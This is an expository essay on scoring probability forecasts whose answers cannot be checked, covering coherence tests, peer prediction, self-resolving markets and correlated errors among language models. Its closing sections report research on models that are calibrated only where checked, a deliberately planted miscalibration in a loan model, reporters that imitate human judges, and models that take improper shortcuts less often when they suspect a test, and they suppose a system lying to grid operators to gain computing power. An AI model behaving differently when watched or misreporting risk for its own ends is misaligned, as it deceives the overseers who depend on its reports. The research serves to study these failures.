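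In one case, a model gave 40.00% to one range, 38.33% to the next and 81.67% to the two combined, although the first two figures add up to 78.33%. A trader betting at these probabilities could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake. That percentage also measures how incoherent the probabilities are, since the smallest adjustment that would remove the contradiction is to raise the first two and lower the third by 1.1 points each.

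The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The most coherent models still tended to be the most accurate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some newer models' Brier scores may be misleadingly good, because their training data could include the stock returns.

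Most of Andrews and Sarkar's other experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence was mostly not random, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. It became more incoherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and when irrelevant remarks were added. One of the most harmful remarks was a note from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. In the worst cases, the guaranteed profit rose about tenfold.

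When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently make its answers agree when given the questions together, but people usually ask one question at a time. Someone who tests coherence with a single long prompt may therefore get a much better result than users would. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes the related difficulty that a language model has no single probability for an answer. The probability of the first word it would write can differ from the probability it states.

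Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7% and 0.8%, three to four times as high as for the next day. This is direct evidence that the model does worse on questions nobody can yet check, although the long-range prompts were also more complicated and the model was sensitive to wording.

### Beliefs that drift predictably

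Coherence also limits how beliefs change over time. A forecaster who gives a claim 70% but expects to give it 80% after more thought should give it 80% now. New evidence may move the forecast either way, but the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the current one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by comparing a model's belief early in its reasoning with its later belief. Across many questions, they fitted the line

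change in belief = constant + M × earlier belief

For a rational reasoner, M is zero. A positive M means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall compared with the average change, so the model's initial belief becomes more entrenched. A negative M means the model tends to move away from its initial belief. Because models' stated confidence is often unreliable, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how strongly each reasoning step supported the claim.

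The study tested six models with three prompts on three kinds of question. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations when the models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 on contested opinions from an online debate forum. At 0.103, if a model's starting probability is 50 points higher on one question than on another, its probability moves about 5 points further up on the first question at each step of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the results.

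The drift was largest on questions with no answer key, which is worrying for uncheckable questions. But many of the forum's questions concern values and may have no true answer, so the drift on them is weak evidence about questions of hidden fact, such as what an AI agent intends.

Predictable drift shows that something is wrong with the earlier belief or the later one, but not which. A model that starts out too cautious and then moves towards the truth would also have a positive M. The forecasting results suggest that this wasn't the main reason for the positive M, because larger drift went with worse Brier scores. Measurement error probably isn't the reason either, because it pushes M down. If a judge overestimates the first belief by chance, the next reading will usually be lower. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to AI agents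 that plan experiments and corrects for this error using the belief from one step earlier.

Other tests have given more mixed results. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models continue simulated sequences of coin flips. The models' predictions mostly behaved like a martingale over short runs but not over long ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small Llama model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning the model to avoid the drift made it more coherent without reducing its accuracy.

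### Coherent and wrong

As the table shows, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because a forecaster can't pass them just by hedging. Paleka and colleagues expect it to be hard to pass many different checks at once without a consistent model of the world.

A model's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. If we swap "rain" and "dry" in all the forecasts of a calibrated, coherent weather forecaster, including the conditional ones, an 80% chance of rain becomes a 20% chance. The new forecasts are exactly as coherent as the old ones, so no coherence check can distinguish the two sets.

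If a model's probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong, but coherent probabilities may be wrong too. A developer can therefore use coherence checks to reject a model or find its weak points, but has to establish its calibration another way.

### From checked claims to unchecked ones

Coherence is more useful when logic connects an unchecked claim to checked ones. Suppose the unchecked claim is that an AI agent deleted a log to hide a mistake. It can be true only if the agent deleted the log, which is checkable. If the probability that the agent deleted the log is 5%, the probability that it did so to hide a mistake can be anything from 0% to 5%.

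The general result is de Finetti's extension theorem. As Andrews (2026) states it in *Revealed Rationality*, a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it can be extended to coherent probabilities for every claim that "and", "or" and "not" can build from the original ones. There are usually many such extensions. To find the limits on U's probability, an analyst lists every logically possible combination of truth values for U and the checked claims, then uses linear programming to find the probabilities for these combinations that match the checked figures and make U as likely or as unlikely as possible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this use of linear programming to work by Nils Nilsson in 1986.

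Good calibration on C can also limit the errors on U. If investigators examine 1,000 cases and find that the agent deleted the log in 50, then it deleted the log to hide a mistake in at most 50. If a model's average probability for U across all 1,000 cases were 12%, investigators would know that it was at least 7 points too high without having to determine the agent's motive in any of them.

More checkable claims can narrow the range of possible probabilities for U. An agent can hide a mistake only if it made one, so U requires both a mistake and a deleted log. If agents make a mistake in 10% of cases and delete the log in 5%, U has a probability of at most 5%. If they do both in 2% of cases, that limit falls to 2%.

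If several checked claims together imply an uncheckable claim U, their probabilities set a lower limit on the probability of U. U can be false only if at least one of these premises is false, and the chance of that is no greater than the sum of their separate chances of being false. If U follows from ten premises that each have a probability of 98%, U has a probability of at least 80%. With 50 such premises, the lower limit is zero.

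These limits are often too wide to help. In the log example, 0.1% and 1.9% are both coherent, though the second is 19 times the first. Two models could assign the same probabilities to every checked claim, follow the rules of probability and still differ this much on motives. A selectively miscalibrated model can therefore be coherent, as long as its errors stay within the limits.

Many unchecked claims have no useful logical connection to checked ones. A strange file name may be good evidence that an agent is smuggling out information, but it doesn't imply this, because innocent agents may also choose strange names. In such cases, the unchecked claim's probability can lie anywhere from 0% to nearly 100%, as with Manski's bounds. Most of a world model's claims about hidden causes are of this kind. Their probabilities depend on how strongly the evidence supports them, which the rules of probability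 don't determine.

The power grid's operators would face the same difficulty after testing a blocked change on a replica. If the replica shows no outage, the change could have caused one on the real grid only if the replica failed to reproduce it. If the probability of such a failure is 5%, the probability of an outage is at most 5%, and that bound is still too high for a guardrail with a 1% limit. The 5% is also an estimate about what would have happened on the real grid, so the operators have replaced one unchecked probability with another. This may still help, since engineers can study how well replicas work using changes they do make.

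### What logical induction proves

No real reasoner can fully meet De Finetti's standard, because it requires full confidence in every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces it with a weaker standard that a computer program can meet.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagined a market in mathematical sentences, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A program sets the prices each day, and these serve as its probabilities, while a slow process of deduction keeps proving more sentences. The program is a logical inductor if no trader who uses an efficient method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The researchers proved that such a program exists, although the one they built is far too slow to use.

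Traders can profit even from sentences that never resolve. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but never settle which. If their prices are 20 cents and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares in each for $5. The shares are worth at least $10 in total, whichever sentence is true. A logical inductor can't keep offering such prices, so it learns to make its probabilities consistent with one another, even for sentences that nobody can prove or disprove.

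The calibration results apply only to sentences that deduction will eventually prove or disprove. Suppose a logical inductor keeps giving probabilities near 80% to sentences in some sequence that a program can list efficiently. If the share of those sentences that are true settles to a fixed value, that value is about 80%. This concerns how often the sentences are actually true, whereas Dawid's theorem described only a forecaster's opinion of its own calibration. The result holds because deduction eventually reveals the answers, so traders could exploit any lasting bias.

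If the share of true sentences never settles, the inductor can look badly calibrated for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence that comes in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a group are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate in time. The right probability for each sentence is 50%. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so at the end of a group the share of true sentences so far is either far above or far below 50%.

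Feedback solves this problem. If the inductor's predictions are far enough apart that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next prediction, its average error on those predictions shrinks towards zero. In the π example, the inductor would predict only one sentence from each group and wait for the answer before moving to the next group.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the long run. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on its 23rd day, and it would still meet the definition, because mistakes on a finite number of days don't allow unlimited profits. The theorems therefore can't show that any particular answer is reliable.

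There is never any feedback on a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sentence's probability still converges to a value that is strictly between 0 and 1 and coherent with the probabilities of all other sentences. The calibration theorems don't determine what the probability should be within those constraints.

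## Scoring forecasts that never resolve

Peer scoring grades a forecast by comparing it with other people's or models' forecasts on the same question instead of with the truth, so it doesn't require the question to resolve. Economists and computer scientists first developed this method for product reviews and surveys, and developers could use the same formulas as rewards for training AI systems.

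The simplest method rewards people for giving the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) describes a computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Rewarding agreement therefore encourages people to guess the common answer and withhold anything only they know.

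### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to pay people for honest reports even when they expect others to disagree. Suppose a new kettle is equally likely to be a good or a bad product. If it is good, 85% of owners have a good experience, and if it is bad, 45% do. An owner whose kettle breaks should think the product is probably bad, but the next owner still has a 54% chance of a good experience. If the shop paid her for matching the next owner's report, she would do best to report a good experience.

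Under peer prediction, the shop turns her report into a forecast of another owner's report and scores it with a proper scoring rule. If she reports a bad experience, the shop forecasts a 54% chance that the other owner will report a good one. If she reports a good experience, it forecasts 71%. With a logarithmic score, where higher is better, she can expect:

honest report: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69

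false report: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that anyone who lies while everyone else is honest expects a lower score. The proof assumes that different experiences lead to different forecasts of the next report. The shop also has to know the 50%, 85% and 45% figures, perhaps from past reviews, and the owners have to agree with them.

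The method can fail when people have extra information about what others will report. Miller and colleagues cite the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which an employee has her own opinion of a plan and a hint of what her boss thinks. If the company scores her report against the boss's, the hint helps her score better, and no scoring rule can make her report only her own opinion.

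### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which doesn't require the organiser to know any probabilities in advance. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. The score for the answer is

log (actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% of people choose an answer and the predicted share was 20%, each person who chose it earns log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the only other answer had a predicted share of 80% and got 70%, the people who chose that one earn log 0.875, or about −0.13. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

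This favours honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who distrusts her bank will usually think distrust is more common than satisfied customers do. She therefore expects the average prediction of distrust to be too low, so she expects "I distrust it" to score well. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough respondents, they start from the same prior, and people with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it about everyone else. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score for the answers.

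The argument fails for someone who knows that her opinion is unusual for reasons that give her no information about other people. It is also unreliable in small groups, where one person's answer noticeably changes the shares.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The formula heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise these, and people made fewer such claims when their pay depended on their scores. The researchers could tell that these claims were false only because they had invented the items.

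### Surrogate scoring rules

The computer scientists Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen developed surrogate scoring rules, which are designed to estimate the score a forecast would have received if the answer were known. The rules use another forecaster's yes-or-no answer in place of the outcome, then correct for how often such answers are wrong.

Let a be the chance that the peer answers "no" when a claim is true, and b the chance that the peer answers "yes" when it is false. Let T be the forecast's Brier score if the claim is true and F its score if the claim is false. The surrogate score is

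if the peer answers "yes": [(1 − b) × T − a × F] / (1 − a − b)

if the peer answers "no": [(1 − a) × F − b × T] / (1 − a − b)

Suppose the forecast is 90%, so T is 0.01 and F is 0.81, and the peer is wrong 20% of the time whether the claim is true or false. The surrogate score is −0.257 after a "yes" and 1.077 after a "no". If the claim is true, the peer answers "yes" 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077, or 0.01, which equals T. If the claim is false, the average is 0.81, which equals F. The score on any single claim can be far off, so the method needs many claims.

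Nobody knows the peer's error rates in advance, so Liu, Wang and Chen estimate them from how often several forecasters agree across many similar questions. They also need to know whether true or false answers are more common among those questions, because otherwise forecasters who are usually right would look the same as forecasters who are usually wrong.

The average surrogate score then provably matches the true one, and each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. The method would therefore measure accuracy as well as reward honesty. But these results require the forecasters' errors to be independent given the true answer, and their error rates to stay the same from question to question. If the forecasters share a mistaken belief, the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

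### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that pays out according to its own last forecast instead of an outcome. Forecasters take turns stating a probability, and each can see all the earlier ones. After each turn, the market closes with some small fixed probability. If the previous forecast was p, the new one is q and the last one before closing is r, the new forecaster earns

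r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% earns about 0.10 if the last forecast is 80% and loses about 0.10 if it is 30%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because no later forecast is far enough after theirs to score them against.

The distance matters because a forecaster can influence the later forecasts that determine her pay. She might exaggerate to push the last forecaster towards certainty, since she is paid more when two confident forecasts agree than when two unsure ones do. Her influence fades as more people with independent evidence forecast in between, and Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how quickly. If each forecaster's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, 45 more forecasters are enough to keep her expected influence on the last forecast below one percentage point.

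With enough forecasters in between, honesty is an equilibrium. The last forecast then combines everyone's evidence, so the market also produces a single best estimate. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, share a prior and have evidence that is independent once the outcome is fixed. Srinivasan and colleagues left testing the market with real forecasters to future work.

### When everybody gives the same answer

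People scored against one another can do well without reporting anything useful. Suppose all the kettle owners agree to report a good experience whatever happens. The shop then learns nothing about the kettle, but each owner scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, compared with an average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. An owner who instead reports a broken kettle scores only −0.62, so nobody has a reason to change.

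Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. The shop could also fund each owner's payment by charging another owner, so the owners can't all gain at once.

The other three methods remove the profit from this kind of collusion. Under the truth serum, an answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts earns log 1, which is zero. With surrogate scoring, a peer who always answers "yes" has a = 0 and b = 1, so the method can't use that peer because the formula would divide by zero. In a self-resolving market, people who all repeat the same probability earn nothing because they never change it, whereas honest forecasters expect to earn something. But giving the same answer is still an equilibrium in that market, because one person can't profit by being honest alone.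 Everyone swapping "yes" and "no" is another equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues consider both less plausible than honesty.

### Honest and wrong

In 1750 most European physicians would have said, sincerely, that bleeding a patient helped to cure a fever. Peer prediction, which scores each answer by how well it predicts other people's answers, could have stopped them from lying about this. But it couldn't have revealed their error, because they had learned from the same teachers and books, so their opinions predicted one another's.

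The theorems mostly concern whether people report what they believe. Whether those beliefs are accurate depends on the evidence people have and how they interpret it. If all the forecasters share a prior that strange file names are innocent, they can honestly give a 5% chance that an AI agent is smuggling out data when the true frequency is 40%.

People's beliefs can sometimes help reveal the truth even when the majority is wrong. In 2017 Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and it is correct. The method works here because some people know both the right answer and the common mistake.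 On an uncheckable question, nobody may have that knowledge.

### Reciprocal scoring

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest reports when the correct answers aren't known, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work in practice. People often can't understand how their reports affect their pay, so the incentive may not influence them.

In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters work in separate groups, and each group earns more the closer its median forecast is to another group's. If the forecasters expect the other group's median to be close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth themselves.

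Karger and colleagues tested a variant on 1,284 people recruited online, who each did ten forecasting tasks. Some participants received no reward for accuracy, some were scored against the truth, and some were told they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The last group was significantly more accurate than the group with no reward for accuracy. But as Lehmann points out, the researchers scored the superforecasters against the truth, so the study didn't test two groups scored only against each other. The participants may also have assumed that superforecasters would be nearly right.

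Lehmann describes an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring forecasts against a group's combined estimate improved forecasts of rare events about as much as using the Brier score did. This is encouraging for a guardrail, which mostly estimates small risks, but the researchers used known outcomes to measure the improvement.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some of the 172 questions would resolve within a few years, while others concerned events as late as 2100, including human extinction. The median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. Because the organisers could not wait for the long-run questions to resolve,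 they used reciprocal scoring, which judges participants on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

The two groups discussed the questions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Rational forecasters with a common prior should agree once they know one another's probabilities, so at least one assumption behind the peer-scoring theorems probably failed here.

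Karger and colleagues also found that people with strong concerns about AI overestimated other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk. This would lower their scores under reciprocal scoring, even though they could still be right about the risk.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology:

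| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual figure for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster change on all of these questions. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so it would be risky to treat their better AI forecasts as proof of better judgement in general.

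The institute also compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so accurate forecasters did not tend to rate the risks higher or lower than inaccurate ones did.

### How strong a link could the tournament have found?

A study of 169 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, so this one would probably have found a strong link between measured accuracy and views on risk but could easily have missed a weak one.

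The link between forecasting skill and views on risk could be stronger than the measured correlation, because 38 questions are a noisy test of skill. Several were about AI benchmarks, so one surprise could affect many answers at once. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. The chance of detecting it would be about 74% if all 169 people had usable scores, and only about 50% if 100 did. The participants were also similar in ability, which makes the effects of ability harder to see. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

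Even a strong correlation would have shown only which side the better short-range forecasters were on, not whether they were right about 2100. To learn whether short-range accuracy carries over to long range, researchers need outcomes at both ranges. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, when researchers will be able to compare forecasts a few years ahead with forecasts eight years ahead. They will never be able to do this for extinction, because no one would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

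### Peer scoring for AI forecasters

AI systems avoid some problems that people have with these methods. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores higher, so the model doesn't have to understand the scoring formula. Developers can also run thousands of forecasters cheaply and keep them from seeing one another's answers.

In 2026 Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen reported using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Their method gives an answer a high score if it helps a separate model predict other models' answers. Earlier training had made one model with 8 billion parameters less truthful. Retraining it with this score as the reward restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the model calculating the rewards had only 135 million parameters.

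This is good evidence that peer scoring can work against a deliberately deceptive model when a much smaller model does the scoring. But a model trained to deceive gives answers that fit badly with other models' answers, while a mistake shared by all the models would fit well and could earn a high score.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market with evidence instead of a last forecast. In its main example, traders bet on which of two language models is better at some task, and can also submit test questions. Once the market has collected enough questions, it counts how many each model got right and picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that did better. At one setting of the formula, a model that got 60% right would be picked over one that got 50% right about 73% of the time. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by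 holding back unfavourable questions.

Hossain and colleagues prove results about the design but don't test it with real traders. The design also changes what traders forecast, because they have to predict which model the submitted questions will favour. The paper considers using peer prediction to verify the evidence, but finds that its guarantees don't carry over directly when the same people trade and verify. Instead, a leading language model is the default judge, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions. An error that the judge shares with the models under test could still go undetected.

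### Models that make the same mistakes

Surrogate scoring and self-resolving markets require forecasters' evidence to be independent given the true answer. If a claim is false, knowing that one forecaster believed it should not help predict whether another did. Language models probably violate this condition often, because they learn from many of the same documents. If a widely copied article contains an error, models from different companies can all repeat it.

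In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. Forecasts from several leading companies' models may therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

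Estimating models' accuracy from how often they agree could give too high a figure if they share mistakes. Suppose half of a large set of claims are true. On 10% of the claims, every model has learned the same wrong answer. On the rest, each model is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Each model is therefore right 81% of the time, and two models agree on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82, or about 84%, of the claims. If all their errors were independent, that much agreement would imply an accuracy of about 91%. The estimate is 10 points too high, and adding more models or more claims of the same kind would not correct it.

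Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models' errors on newer Polymarket events. At that correlation, averaging six equally good models reduces the random part of their error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones, and averaging an unlimited number would match only 1.6. Some of the correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast look wrong, and that part doesn't violate the theorems. To measure the part that does, researchers would have to check whether models' forecasts rise and fall together among events with the same outcome.

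Shared training also recreates the problem of the yes man. A model trained on the same text as other models can predict their answers fairly well, whether or not those answers are true. If developers reward it for matching them, training may strengthen its ability to predict the consensus. In the extreme case, copies of one model could all settle on the same uninformative answer without communicating, because whatever leads one copy to that answer leads the others there too.

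Suppose the power grid's operators trained three guardrails on manuals that leave out an old relay, then scored them against one another on blocked changes. All three might give a 3% risk to a change that would trip the relay, and get excellent peer scores. The operators would learn more from guardrails with different evidence, such as one that uses only sensor readings and another that uses only a simulation. They could check on permitted changes whether these guardrails still make the same mistakes as each other, but they would have to assume that the result also holds for blocked changes.

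If the operators can test a few blocked changes on a replica of the grid, they may not need peer scoring. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a small chance of learning the answer. The operators could test one in 50 blocked changes, chosen at random, and multiply the scores on those by 50. The guardrail's expected reward would be the same as if they tested every change, provided it couldn't predict which ones they would pick.

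## How a predictor can be calibrated only where it is checked

If a guardrail could predict which blocked changes the operators will test, it could be accurate about those and badly wrong about the others, and its record would look the same as that of a guardrail calibrated everywhere. But a model can be miscalibrated only on unchecked questions without predicting which ones will be checked. Training may fail to constrain the unchecked answers, or may teach the model to predict what a checker would conclude instead of what is true.

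### Answers that training leaves to chance

Training adjusts a model's parameters when its answer to a question differs from the known answer. Because the same parameters produce all its answers, this also changes its answers to questions without known answers, but training doesn't directly push those answers towards the truth.

Suppose senior engineers wrote all the small changes in the power grid's record and junior engineers wrote all the large ones. The small changes caused outages 0.1% of the time and the large ones 0.9%. One guardrail could learn to predict risk from a change's size, and another from its author's seniority. Their predictions would match on every change in the record. But for a large change by a senior engineer, the first would predict a 0.9% chance of an outage and the second 0.1%, and nothing in the record shows which is right.

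*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network's answers to checked questions can leave its other answers almost unconstrained. The proof covers feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. Someone can choose a region by setting upper and lower limits on some of the inputs, then add neurons that detect inputs in that region and shift the network's confidence there without changing any output outside it. If all the checked questions are outside the region, no score based on them can reveal the change.

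A dishonest lender could make a model artificially unsure about certain applicants and then turn them away because of the "uncertainty". To study this risk, researchers trained a loan model to be underconfident about applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. This group made up about 2% of applicants. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%, but calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029. An auditor could therefore detect the change, but only by testing enough applicants from this group. In tests on several datasets, detection got worse as the researchers removed more of the affected cases from the auditor's sample.

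Rabanser and colleagues caused this miscalibration on purpose, so their work shows that it is possible, not that ordinary training often produces it.

### A diamond in a vault

A model can also learn the wrong target. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, using plans too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and the camera footage so far and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people.

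Under some plans, the camera still shows a diamond after the real one is gone, for instance because a robber has swapped it for a convincing fake. If the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because of the swap, its calculations must reflect the swap in some way. The owners would like to ask it whether the real diamond is still there. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report facts it has worked out but people can't see.

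An obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in words. People would train it on cases simple enough that they are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The direct translator puts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
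- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan, and reports that.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
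| A robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

In all the training cases, as in the first two rows, people can tell what happened. The reporters give the same answers in these cases, so they get the same score under any scoring rule, and training could produce either reporter. Likewise, if people's probabilities are calibrated on the cases they can check, a reporter that copies those probabilities is calibrated on those cases.

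If training rewards agreement with the labels, mistakes in those labels would push the reporter away from the truth and towards the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and fakes fool them in 100. The direct translator disagrees with those 100 labels, so it appears to be right 99% of the time, while the human simulator matches all 10,000.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can find a plausible failure. They don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. They also think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argues that a Scientist AI might leave out some of what it has learned, but that its confident answers could be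 trusted.

### Answers that depend on the checker

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) discusses a reason for optimism. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so for a model that already has a good grasp of the truth, the truth may be easier to learn than a checker's scattered mistakes. But some mistakes are systematic and just as easy to learn. For example, if checkers prefer answers that agree with them, a model could learn the very simple rule of agreeing with the checker.

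The researchers tested a remedy on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They showed it one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The model earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the imaginary evaluator was. In one version of the training, each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. Afterwards, they told the model that its evaluator was completely strict, which they had never done in training.

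The false-agreement rate was 21.6% for this version, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. It rose again when the researchers described a more lenient evaluator. Results varied widely, and in three of the nine training runs the model kept its original habit of agreeing with users. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to judge the same sum differently depending on who will mark it.

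Harris and colleagues hope that developers can use this to describe an ideal evaluator and get better answers than their real evaluators could reward directly. They could check whether this had worked for sums, but on an uncheckable question, developers would have to trust that the model had correctly extrapolated from the flawed evaluators it was trained on to one that doesn't exist.

### Recognising a test

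A model may also answer differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs.

That figure alone doesn't show that the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. If it had the same suspicion in 96% of ordinary conversations, the suspicion would be almost no help in identifying tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that each of 12 models, given one test and one real interaction, would pick out the test more than three times in four. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so what models write about being tested can understate this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that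 the internal states of six open-weight models also differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from behaving differently because of it, and cites a figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, evidence from the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema notes that this doesn't show how the model would have behaved without that awareness, or whether the awareness made its behaviour better or worse.

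*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gives a more direct comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut, and it took one in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

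These studies measured behaviour, not the accuracy of stated probabilities, but a similar effect on probabilities could plausibly occur, even without a hidden motive. If developers reward careful estimates mainly on prompts that look like exam questions, a model may learn to be careful only on such prompts. Worse, a system with its own goals might give accurate estimates whenever it expected a check, but otherwise falsely tell the grid operators that a change was safe if that change would give it more computing power.

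### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave different signs:

| | Training left the answer to chance | The model copies a checker | The model recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it goes wrong | On questions unlike the checked ones | Where the checker would be mistaken | Where it doesn't expect a check |
| Direction of the errors | Could be either | Towards the checker's opinion | Depends on what training rewarded, or on the system's goals |
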